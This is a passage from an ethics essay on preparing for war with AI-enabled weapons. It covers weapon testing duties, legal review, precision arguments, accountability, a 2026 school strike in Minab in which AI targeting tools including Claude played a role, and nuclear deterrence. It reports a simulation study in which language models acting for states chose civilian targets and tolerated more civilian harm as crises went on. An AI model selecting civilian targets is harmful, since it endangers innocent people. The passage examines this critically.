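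Even if a state is justified in having an army, it must still justify what it does with that army in peacetime. David Rodin, in *Justice between Wars* (2021), argues that Dobos has opened up an ethics of military policy outside conflict, which covers what a state buys, how it trains, where it places its forces and how it uses them in diplomacy. For example, a drone squadron that is harmless at home may be a threat at a base ten minutes' flight from a rival's radar stations. Rodin also sees "the seeds of a powerful pacifist argument" in the link between preparing and fighting. The argument might be that a state can fight a just war only if it has an army, so if keeping an army is wrong, hardly any state could ever fight justly. Fabre's reply answers that argument only for armies that impose reasonable burdens.

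### Build it, but test it first

Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic apply these ideas to AI most fully in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023). They agree with Fabre that a state may keep an army, and they think it may invest in AI weapons to protect its people, given that several other states are interested in such weapons. This is a short form of the necessity argument, and they do little to defend it, focusing instead on the conditions a state must meet. It must test a weapon rigorously and review its legality before fielding it, and develop it in a way that does not frighten other states into fielding theirs untested.

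They apply these duties to any weapon that uses AI in selecting targets, even if a human makes the final decision, because the software shapes what the human sees. Such software tends to be brittle, so it can fail outside the conditions it was built for, sometimes without the operator noticing. It is often opaque, so the operator can't find out why it recommended a target. In a crisis, a brittle system may misjudge the other side's intentions, and the other side cannot tell whether the system's reaction was ordered or was a fault. Once fighting begins, two such systems could trade attacks faster than their commanders could stop them.

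Military engineers call the testing process TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In verification they check that the weapon meets its specification, and in validation they check that the specification serves the user's purpose. An interceptor specified to destroy anything approaching at 900 kilometres an hour, about the speed of some cruise missiles, could pass verification and still shoot down an airliner, which flies at about the same speed. Regan and Davidovic want tests to show that a weapon predictably acts as the laws of war require, because a commander can't rely on its conscience as she might on a colleague's.

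Nobody can test a weapon in every situation it will face, so Regan and Davidovic want armies to keep testing it throughout its life. They also want armies to test it again when they send it somewhere new or when updates have in effect made it a different weapon. Where the risks are high, developers should prefer data from real conditions to simulations. Developers should also compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job, and make sure its failures cause no harm.

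A state needs to test the operators along with the machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, under great stress, believed it was descending towards the ship. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the crew's mistake.

Regan and Davidovic also favour gradual fielding. An army can certify only some of a weapon's functions at first, then give the weapon more freedom step by step, as a hospital does with a trainee doctor. Meanwhile, it can continue testing the riskier functions.

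To avoid alarming rivals, they suggest that a state should:

- avoid claiming a decisive military advantage, and avoid declaring an "AI arms race";
- commit itself publicly to ethical principles, testing and legal review;
- work out common definitions of the main terms with other states;
- share general information about how it tests weapons, and perhaps about how to limit them and shut them down safely;
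- help to develop common codes of conduct;
- in time, allow some inspection, for instance by letting outsiders watch a system operate without seeing its algorithms;
- agree on red lines, such as areas closed to autonomous weapons or a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapon systems.

Speaking with restraint is the easiest of these steps, and President Trump did not take it when he promised that nobody would come close to competing with the United States. Some boasting may help, since a weapon deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. Regan and Davidovic accept this, and they ask governments to show that they could defeat an attack but not to claim an overwhelming advantage.

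Regan and Davidovic are too hopeful about public commitments, which they describe as a "costly signal" to other states. A government gives up very little by promising to test. It makes a sacrifice only later, when it holds back a weapon it wants because the tests are unfinished, and a rival can rarely see why a secret weapon is late. Sharing safety methods is a more convincing signal because the state that shares them risks making its rival's weapons more reliable. They leave each state to weigh that risk against the danger of facing unreliable weapons.

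Their framework also gives little guidance on whether a state may refuse limits on AI-enabled weapons. *Jus Ante Bellum and AI-enabled Weapons* (Davidovic and Regan, 2025) restates both duties but sets aside calls to prohibit or restrict these weapons. A government could fulfil every duty on testing and still not have justified refusing the treaty that 120 countries want.

### How little the law requires

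Lubin found that three bodies of international law do little to regulate preparation for war. The United Nations Charter forbids threats of force, which might cover massing troops on a border, but lawyers have never settled how far the ban extends, and it hardly applies to developing software. The International Criminal Court can prosecute people for planning or preparing a war of aggression, but the threshold is very high. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, so careless design in peacetime usually doesn't count as one.

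The rule closest to what Regan and Davidovic want is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires states to review whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful. Lubin counts 174 parties to the protocol, including China and Russia but not the United States, India, Iran or Israel. Only a few states have publicly acknowledged conducting these reviews, and they have no agreed standard. It is also unclear whether a "method of warfare" includes software that only recommends targets, like much of what the three great powers are building. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, but it publishes only the procedure, so officials in Beijing cannot check the findings.

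Lubin draws on Anthony Pfaff's work on the ethics of acquiring disruptive military technologies to argue that technologies such as AI make these gaps more serious by automating decisions, putting operators at a distance and obscuring which human was responsible. An investigator who looks back to the design stage can still find the people who handed a decision to the machine. Lubin thinks new treaties may be the best remedy for military AI, and that in other areas lawyers could read existing duties more broadly, such as the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. So far such readings are mostly theoretical.

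Even a thorough legal review of a weapon would settle only part of the moral question. Reviewers check whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, but they do not have to consider whether the country needs it or how a rival will respond.

### An interceptor one year early

Suppose a navy's rival is building large numbers of anti-ship missiles, and the navy has developed an autonomous interceptor to stop them. Full testing will take two more years, and the rival will keep arming during that time. If the navy drops half the tests, it can have the interceptor on its ships in one year.

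Protecting a crew from attack is a just cause, and it supports building the interceptor. But the cause will be equally just a year later, so it doesn't settle when the navy should install the interceptor. The navy's purpose is also harder to judge than it seems, because a fleet protected from missiles can sail closer to the rival's coast, which the rival will notice.

Cutting the tests is necessary only if nothing less dangerous would protect the crews during the extra year. The navy could pay for more test ranges, keep its ships further from the missiles or buy more of its older defences. It could also field the interceptor gradually by allowing the automatic mode only on the open sea, far from air routes, and requiring the crew's approval everywhere else. A navy that hasn't considered these options can't claim that it had to cut the tests. But suppose they would provide only two thirds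 of the protection. Just war theorists agree that a state should choose the less harmful of two equally effective methods, but they have no agreed rule for how much protection it must give up when the less harmful method is also less effective.

Assessing proportionality requires numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack during that year, and the interceptor would save 1,400 lives in an attack. Fielding it early then saves 28 lives on average (0.02 × 1,400). If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the half-tested version will shoot down an airliner with 200 people on board, early fielding causes 10 deaths on average (0.05 × 200). It seems proportionate if all deaths count equally. But Fabre grants that it is worse to endanger people wrongfully than to fail to protect them. If each death the navy causes counts three times as much as one it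 fails to prevent, the 10 deaths count as 30, which outweighs the 28 lives saved, and early fielding is no longer proportionate.

The interceptor might also fire at one of the rival's patrol aircraft and start a war. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 and the war would kill 50,000 people, this risk adds another 50 expected deaths. With these deaths included, early fielding looks reckless even if all deaths count equally.

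Nobody knows these numbers, and the navy is in a particularly bad position to estimate the chance of a fault because it wants to drop half the interceptor's tests. Those tests would provide some of the evidence it needs to show that dropping them was proportionate. How much evidence it loses depends on which tests it drops. It could reasonably skip trials of how ice affects the launcher if the ships are bound for the tropics, but not trials of whether the software can tell a missile from an airliner. An official who asks which rules he can waive, as Hegseth did, therefore needs each test assessed separately.

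The rule of last resort fits this case worst, because installing an interceptor is not war and the rule does not literally apply. If we extend it so that a state may arm only after talks have failed, the state may arm too late, because a defence has to be ready before force becomes the last resort. The rule makes more sense when applied to haste. The navy should then try fielding the interceptor gradually, and offer the rival a mutual limit, before it cuts any tests that protect bystanders. But talks can go on for years, and the theory does not specify when they have failed.

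The criteria still support a middle course for a navy that faces no particular crisis. It may build the interceptor and field a restricted version while it finishes the tests. It could also announce how far from its ships the automatic mode operates, so the rival's pilots can stay clear.

A navy has a stronger case for haste if it has good intelligence that an attack is close. If the chance of attack is 30 per cent instead of 2, the interceptor saves 420 lives on average. It also causes 60 deaths on average, which count as 180 if deaths caused by the navy are given three times the weight, so haste is better either way. But a shot at a patrol aircraft is also most likely to start a war during a crisis. If that chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the interceptor causes 510 deaths on average, and waiting is better again. Two admirals who both accept just war theory could therefore disagree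 about whether to wait because they estimate one probability differently.

### Policy preferences with a Latin name

Wertheimer suspects that writers on *jus ante bellum* started with policies they already favoured and gave them a Latin name so that they would share the prestige of the older just war rules. The writers' differing conclusions give his suspicion some support. Van der Linden argued for a ban on weaponised drones, Haines for a duty to prepare for war, and Regan and Davidovic, writing some years after Wertheimer, for conditional permission to build AI weapons.

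Wertheimer also offers a test for telling a real rule of just war from a policy preference: we can reasonably hope that most states will one day accept the rule and submit to penalties for breaking it. That hope is reasonable only if each state gains when the others comply, even if it gains nothing from complying itself. Van der Linden's principles do badly on this test. Everyone agrees that a country should balance its security against health and education, but no international court could decide whether it has struck the right balance. A country that let a court decide would also lose much of its independence.

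A duty to test weapons is more promising. The United States benefits if China tests its interceptors properly, because a faulty one might shoot down an American aircraft and start a war, and China benefits from American tests for the same reason. States have already included legal review of weapons in a treaty, so that duty, at least, has support beyond philosophers. It is harder to see how penalties would work while test results are secret, but inspectors could start by checking whether a state has a testing procedure at all.

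The duty not to alarm rivals is weaker. As Wertheimer observes, whether an act endangers peace depends on how other states respond, and politicians constantly disagree about which acts do. A tribunal could not sensibly punish a president for calling his country's drones the best in the world. Most of this duty is good advice rather than a rule, although states could write specific limits into treaties, such as areas closed to autonomous weapons.

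Wertheimer adds that leaving a duty out of just war theory does not make it less important. A navy that shoots down an airliner with an interceptor it had not finished testing has wronged the passengers, whether or not the rule it broke belongs to just war theory.

### If the rival skips its tests

A realist will object that a state that restrains itself alone gives an advantage to less scrupulous rivals. If one navy tests a new weapon for two years and its rival tests for only one, then for a year only the rival's ships will carry the weapon. Wertheimer's account of rules might seem to support this objection, because if a state accepts a rule for what it gains when others comply, a rival that ignores the rule takes that gain away.

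Whether a state must keep taking safety precautions that its rival neglects depends on whom they protect. Testing a navy's AI weapons protects airline passengers, fishermen and the navy's own crews, who have broken no rule, as well as the rival. The rival's carelessness does not permit the navy to endanger them, just as a state may not bomb hospitals even if its enemy does. But sharing safety methods or opening weapons to inspection mainly benefits the rival, so a state can reasonably stop if it gets nothing in return.

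Realists may also overestimate what the rival gains by skipping tests. It gets a weapon sooner, but the weapon may not work, and a captain who does not trust his interceptor may leave it switched off. Regan and Davidovic point out that states ordinarily have their own reasons to test, because they want to control their weapons.

Sometimes, though, an untested weapon works well enough, and people die while a state waits to test it. Ukraine could not be expected to spend two years perfecting a defence against drones that hit its cities every week. Fabre's limit on excessive burdens also applies to testing, and a full programme of tests can be too great a burden for people under bombardment. The United States and China are not under bombardment, so to claim the same exception, either government would need good evidence that an attack is near, and its rival's arming is not enough.

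## Could more precise weapons make development a duty?

Careful testing protects bystanders from faulty weapons, and a weapon that works well might also harm fewer of them than the soldiers and bombs that armies use now. Some just war theorists think this possibility creates a duty to develop such weapons. They argue that if a weapon would keep a state's own soldiers safer or spare civilians, with no moral drawback, then a state that chooses not to build it lets people die whom it could have saved. Just war theorists find this argument hard to dismiss because it defends military AI as a way to protect the same people their theory is meant to protect.

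### Keeping soldiers out of danger

An officer who has a robot that can defuse a bomb should not send a sergeant to do it by hand. In 2010 Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, generalized this into a "principle of unnecessary risk". *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes it in full. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to a risk of death unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. The safer means must also not be unjust or make the world worse. Strawser concluded that the armed forces have a duty to use a remotely piloted drone on a just mission if it can do a pilot's job about equally well.

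The principle applies only when the goal is good, so an invader cannot appeal to it. He could protect his pilots better by keeping them at home. A state also may not make its soldiers safer by endangering civilians. In the Kosovo war of 1999, about 500 civilians died, while NATO's side suffered no deaths. The military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some extra risk to spare civilians. A drone can remove this trade-off, because it can fly low and slowly without endangering a pilot. Olsthoorn therefore thinks that rejecting drones because they spare pilots the risk could leave both pilots and civilians in more danger, merely to prove the pilots' courage.

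Strawser did not extend his argument to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them outweighed his principle. The philosopher Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A pilot in a bunker in Nevada is already safe from the enemy, so replacing her with software would save few lives on her side. But she can still suffer trauma, and she risks being to blame for a wrongful death, which Riesen calls a moral risk. He thinks an army ought to use autonomous weapons once they follow the laws of war as reliably, on average, as weapons under human control. If they can't yet do that, the state has strong reasons to spend time and money developing them, much as Fabre's bystander had a reason to learn to swim.

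To explain moral risk, Riesen imagines a strike on a house that holds three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven people votes. Even if both are equally likely to choose wrongly, he prefers the panel, because it is better for eleven people to share the blame than for one person to bear it all. He compares this with pain, which is worse when one person suffers it intensely than when many suffer it slightly. Designers, testers and officials would likewise share the blame for an autonomous weapon's mistakes.

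The argument about trauma is persuasive, but the argument about blame is weaker. Fear of blame helps make people careful, so if a hundred officials share the blame equally, each may check less. Riesen answers that shared blame might make a pilot careless but cannot affect a machine. That is true of the machine, but shared blame can still affect the people who design it and decide where to send it.

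### Machines without anger or fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, arguing that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, to the benefit of civilians. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure who is in front of it. It feels no rage when a comrade dies. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they shot down the airliner. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and report crimes committed by soldiers beside it.

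Arkin supports this with a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the US Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

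These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but not that machines would do better. Much of the misconduct in the survey, such as kicking a man at a checkpoint, happens in work that a targeting program would not take over. Armies also kill civilians because they don't know who is in a building, and an emotionless machine with the same bad information will make the same mistake. Arkin admits that "daunting problems" remain, including how to distinguish fighters from civilians and how to put the laws of war into a form that a machine can apply.

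Riesen adds that armies could hold robots to stricter rules than soldiers. Nobody dies when an enemy destroys a robot, so commanders could require more certainty about a target before it fires, or have it use non-lethal force. The engineer John Canning hoped to build a weapon that would attack guns instead of the people carrying them. A frightened soldier might shoot a farmer who keeps a rifle for protection, but Canning's machine would destroy only the rifle.

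Bob Underwood, a retired US Army colonel, thinks greater precision also changes what an army owes to other people. In *Great Power, Responsibility, and Killing in War* (2025), written in his own name for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, he argues that competition between great powers does not weaken the duty to protect the innocent. We praise people who attempt a very dangerous rescue but don't blame those who decline. If precise weapons let an army protect strangers from unjust attack at little risk, protecting them may become obligatory. Underwood also wants commanders to give up a little effectiveness where the moral gain is large, for instance by offering enemies a choice before attacking them. By his reasoning, a state that used its new precision only to hit more targets would not have met its obligations.

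### Who is to blame when the machine chooses?

All of this assumes that the new weapons raise no moral problems of their own. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that they do. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A court could try a pilot who did this for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom it could try when there was no pilot.

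Nobody could fairly blame the programmers if they had warned the army that such errors were possible. A machine that learns from experience will also do things they could not predict, and we don't hold parents responsible for what their grown children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to punish him. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but are too young to bear the blame. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that somebody can be held responsible for their deaths, because otherwise we treat them like vermin.

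Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. Riesen uses their work to show who could be to blame when a weapon errs. Regulators could limit how often it may err, as they do for other machines. The makers would be to blame if it errs more often than that, a commander if he uses it in conditions it wasn't built for, and the regulators if they set the limit too high.

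This answers Sparrow for weapons whose errors people can measure beforehand. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like artillery, whose commander remains responsible when a shell goes astray. His argument therefore does not apply to a ship's missile defence, and it will apply to a drone swarm only if the swarm's choices become much harder to foresee. But he also noticed that a similar problem arises when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may fire at the wrong aircraft because the computer was wrong, and it is then unclear how much he is to blame.

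### Should a person make the decision?

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, objects to them even if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He compares killing in war to a trial, where a defendant is entitled to have people hear her case and consider whether the rules fit it, even if a program would make fewer mistakes than a judge. He thinks taking a life likewise requires someone to consider that life and decide, and that a machine can't do this because it does not understand what it would be taking. Pope Leo XIV also rejects handing lethal decisions to machines, on religious grounds.

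Suppose soldiers strike the wrong people in 10 cases out of 100 and a machine would do so in 5. Insisting on a human decision then seems to lead to five more wrong strikes, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families. Asaro reasonably replies that the software could advise the soldier instead of replacing him. The army would then get most of the machine's accuracy and keep the human judgement.

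Riesen thinks that human judgement is still present, because people decide in advance what counts as surrender and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and the weapon carries out their decisions. He and Asaro therefore disagree about whether following a rule written months earlier for thousands of cases can count as considering the person killed. The question hardly matters when the target is an incoming missile with nobody aboard. But Asaro's answer, that it cannot, is more convincing when the target is a man on a roof who may be holding either a rifle or an aerial, because the people who wrote the rule may never have imagined such a case.

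His compromise works only if the soldier really checks the advice. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA, feared that systems built for efficiency would weaken human judgement and dilute responsibility (Kritski and Almeida, 2026, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*).

### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

A more precise weapon can still kill more innocent people if an army uses it more often. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a year and 10 of them hit the wrong target. New software cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent. It also makes strikes quicker to plan and less risky for the army's own side, so the army carries out 400 a year. The number of strikes that hit the wrong target doubles from 10 to 20.

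The original 100 strikes now go wrong 5 times instead of 10, which is the improvement Arkin hopes for. But the additional 300 go wrong 15 times, so the army makes 20 mistakes in total. With half the error rate, it makes more mistakes than before if it more than doubles its strikes. To carry out 400 strikes with no more than 10 mistakes, it would have to cut the error rate to 2.5 per cent.

Whether the new software is an improvement depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If the army would have made the extra 300 strikes with its old weapons, 30 would have gone wrong, so the software also prevents 15 mistakes in those strikes. If it would not have made them at all, the 15 that go wrong with the new software are additional mistakes. Olsthoorn notes that drones may kill fewer civilians than piloted aircraft would on the same mission, but states also use them where they would never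 send a pilot, as the United States did for targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen.

The extra strikes also hit 285 intended targets, and in a just war that might shorten the fighting. But commanders usually attack the most important targets first. The last 300 strikes will probably achieve less than the first 100, but each poses the same 5 per cent risk to bystanders.

Riesen answers that this objection could apply to any technology that makes fighting safer, and that critics have not shown autonomous weapons to be different. He is right that critics need evidence of the effect, but so does anyone who says that states have a duty to build these weapons because they will save civilians, since that claim is about the total number of deaths. An army could also prevent the problem by limiting its strikes so that the total does not rise.

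### What happened in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a cruise missile struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under twelve, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International established from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

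American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half. Palantir's Maven system helped by combining satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, ranking targets, and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Anthropic's Claude did some of this work. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had picked the school as a target.

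Former military officials blamed people instead. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they said the base would have been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance. A closer look at the images or a simple internet search might have revealed the school, so more use of AI could have prevented the strike.

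A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, later explained how the error had gone uncorrected. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating its record. Commanders could have ordered an extra check of the intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did.

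An internal Pentagon investigation partly blamed reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's account of the investigation, which puts the toll at 123 children. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming assault had left them less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools to look for errors that human reviewers may have missed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd.

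These accounts are more compatible than the argument over "humans or AI" suggests. People supplied the wrong information, and other people relied on software to catch the error. This resembles Sparrow's case of the pilot and his computer, and it weakens Asaro's compromise, because a person who expects the software to catch errors may stop looking for them. But outsiders know about the investigation only through officials who spoke to reporters, and some of those officials may have wanted to shift the blame.

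One strike also cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more or less common. Investigators would have to compare similar strikes planned with and without it, and the available figures don't make that comparison. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, but human analysts are supposed to catch its errors before anyone fires. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Missing a hidden tank is a different failure from bombing a school, though a system that misses tanks may not be ready to be trusted to avoid schools.

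In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models make decisions for states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per crisis, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. These were ordinary commercial models, now out of date, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions behave in war. But the results are a reason not to assume that a machine's lack of anger will make it more restrained than a soldier.

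### A duty to hurry?

Some people use the moral case for autonomous weapons to argue for deploying them quickly. *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, criticises the Pentagon's approval process for these weapons as slow and likely to leave the United States behind. It says there is a moral imperative to deploy them rapidly, to protect American troops and improve the chance of success.

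But the duty applies only to weapons that are better, and hurrying makes it harder to find out which ones are. Suppose an army's current weapon hits the wrong target 10 per cent of the time, and a company claims that its new one does so only 5 per cent of the time. The army runs 20 trials and sees one mistake, which matches the company's claim. A weapon no better than the old one would do at least that well by luck 39 per cent of the time. If the army runs 200 trials and sees 10 mistakes, that probability falls below 1 per cent. Even then, the trials have to resemble a war in which the enemy hides and adapts.

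Waiting also does harm when an army is already at war, as Ukraine's is. If the new weapon is as good as the company says, an army that makes 100 strikes a year with the old one will hit the wrong target five more times for each year of delay.

Such an army could meanwhile field the part of the software that only prevents strikes. A program that compares a target list with public maps and flags possible schools cannot start an attack, so its mistakes are much less dangerous than those of a weapon that fires. The program would still need testing, and staff would have to keep making their own checks as if it weren't there.

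In a magazine debate, Arkin (2015) opposed a permanent ban on autonomous weapons but supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until they can reduce civilian deaths. He also called for a great deal of research, so he presumably did not mean to stop all work on them. After the moratorium, he would use them only alongside soldiers and for narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms or fighting another state's army where there are few civilians. A government could accept treaty limits along these lines and still fulfill any duty that follows from his argument.

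The argument gives even less support to seeking superiority. Riesen thinks the United States should develop these weapons whatever China and Russia do, because his reasons concern soldiers and civilians, not the balance of power. If Chinese drones also became better at recognising schools, fewer children would die, so anyone who wanted these weapons for the sake of civilians should be pleased, and would even have a reason to give China the software. A government might still refuse to share it, since an enemy who knows how the software recognises a school could disguise a barracks as one.

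## Does deterrence justify building AI forces?

Preventing a war would spare everyone near a target, while more precise weapons might spare only some of them. Palmer Luckey claimed that the kind of weapon his company sells can prevent war when he spoke of "mutually assured destruction" in February 2026, in the interview reported by The Indian Express. Alexander Karp of Palantir is blunter in a quotation given by Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) in *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*. He says that he wants less war, and that the only way to stop it is to have the best technology and frighten America's adversaries.

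If they are right, the case for arming is strong, because weapons that are never used cost only money. But Luckey's comparison to mutually assured destruction is loose. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other's society even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. No drone fleet can do that, and the United States, Russia and China already have nuclear weapons that can. AI forces would have to deter something that nuclear weapons don't, most obviously an invasion of Taiwan, since Chinese leaders may doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war over the island.

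Another problem with Karp's version is that if only the best technology deters, one side is always undeterred, because two rivals can't both have the best. Abou-Elias and Hartung object that Israel has used Palantir's technology in Gaza, in a war that has killed more than 70,000 Palestinians. A government that buys a weapon to deter one enemy may use it on another, though this doesn't refute deterrence.

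### May a state threaten what it may not do?

Philosophers worked out most of the ethics of deterrence for nuclear weapons. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation must intend to carry out the threat, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. Yet retaliating after an attack would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people, including many in other countries, and would not bring back anyone the nation had lost.

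Most people believe it is wrong to intend an act one knows to be wrong. A man who plans to shoot his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is a bad man, even if the insult never comes. By this principle, if retaliation would be wrong, the nation may not intend it, and so may not use that intention to deter. Kavka thought the principle fails in such cases. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. A leader can intend to retaliate without any wish to do so. Kavka therefore concluded that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to perform.

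He assumes that when enormous harm is at stake, a government should do whatever has the best expected result, provided it runs only a small risk of doing something evil. Suppose that without a threat of retaliation there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 50 million people, or 5 million deaths on average. The threat cuts that chance to 1 per cent, but an attack followed by retaliation would kill 100 million. That is 1 million deaths on average, so making the threat is much better. But if keeping missiles ready to fire adds a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war by mistake, the average rises to 5 million, the same as without the threat.

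Kavka also argued that a rational and good leader can't sincerely intend to retaliate, because she knows she would have decisive reasons not to. To protect her people, she would have to either make herself worse, perhaps by learning to care more about revenge than about innocent lives, or hand the decision to somebody who already does or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which former American officials discussed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

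The leader builds a machine that retaliates automatically knowing what it will do, even if it seems to let her deter without corrupting herself. Once it is running, she can't call off the retaliation, whereas a person who had threatened to retaliate might still decide not to.

In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis agreed with much of Kavka's analysis but stressed that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. A threat may be wrong simply because it is too risky or unlikely to work. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan likewise rejected the argument from wrongful intentions but held that there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence. Solving Kavka's puzzle therefore answers only one objection to deterrence.

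### Emergencies that never end

Walzer reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that a nation fighting a just war may attack civilians if that is the only way to avoid a defeat that is imminent and morally disastrous. He called this a "supreme emergency", and his main example was Britain in 1940, when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone and had little but its bombers to fight with. He thought the exemption lapsed once Britain had other ways to win, long before the war ended, but Britain kept bombing German cities.

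Walzer then applied the idea to nuclear deterrence, which he thought made supreme emergency a permanent condition. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes Walzer's reluctant defence: "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it". Walzer thought carrying out the threat would be so terrible that making it was defensible by comparison.

Critics say Walzer's supreme emergency exemption contradicts his own attacks on realism and terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies that Walzer's limits on the exemption are strict enough to avoid the contradiction. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* (2020), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises the possibility that our enemies could claim the exemption too. He reads Walzer as exploring what happens when the stakes are so high that ordinary restraint breaks down, not proposing a change to the laws of war.

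Governments that want new weapons often describe their position as desperate. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examined the reasons they have given since 1945 for acquiring nuclear weapons, including self-defence, peaceful effects and supreme emergency, and judged most of them badly flawed. Being a year behind in drones would not meet Walzer's test for supreme emergency, which requires a danger that is both imminent and catastrophic. A country with an ocean on each side and nuclear submarines is not about to be conquered. A small country facing an invasion fleet might qualify, but it would need the exemption only to attack civilians, not to attack the fleet.

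### What the American bishops accepted

In the pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), America's National Conference of Catholic Bishops refused to go as far as Kavka or Walzer. The bishops held that nobody may intend to kill the innocent, even to deter a nuclear war or to save people they love. American officials had assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops also learned that the US war plan listed 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone, and officials admitted that a substantial attack on such targets would kill almost as many people as an attack on the cities themselves. The bishops judged such a strike disproportionate, even if its planners did not intend to kill civilians.

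But the bishops gave deterrence "strictly conditioned" acceptance, following Pope John Paul II, who had said the year before that deterrence based on balance could still be acceptable as a step towards disarmament. (Later popes have abandoned this position.) They set three conditions. Deterrence must exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so plans to fight and "prevail" in a nuclear war are unacceptable. A state may have enough to deter but may not seek superiority. And it must judge each new weapon by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

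They opposed weapons that threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, because these would be most useful in a first strike and would make the other side fear one. They also warned against letting more sophisticated command systems become "hair triggers" that would launch missiles automatically on a warning of attack.

Some bishops feared that governments would use even a conditional acceptance of deterrence to justify an arms build-up. This is a fair worry about Luckey's argument too, because a government can invoke deterrence without accepting any of the conditions.

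### Threatening ships instead of cities

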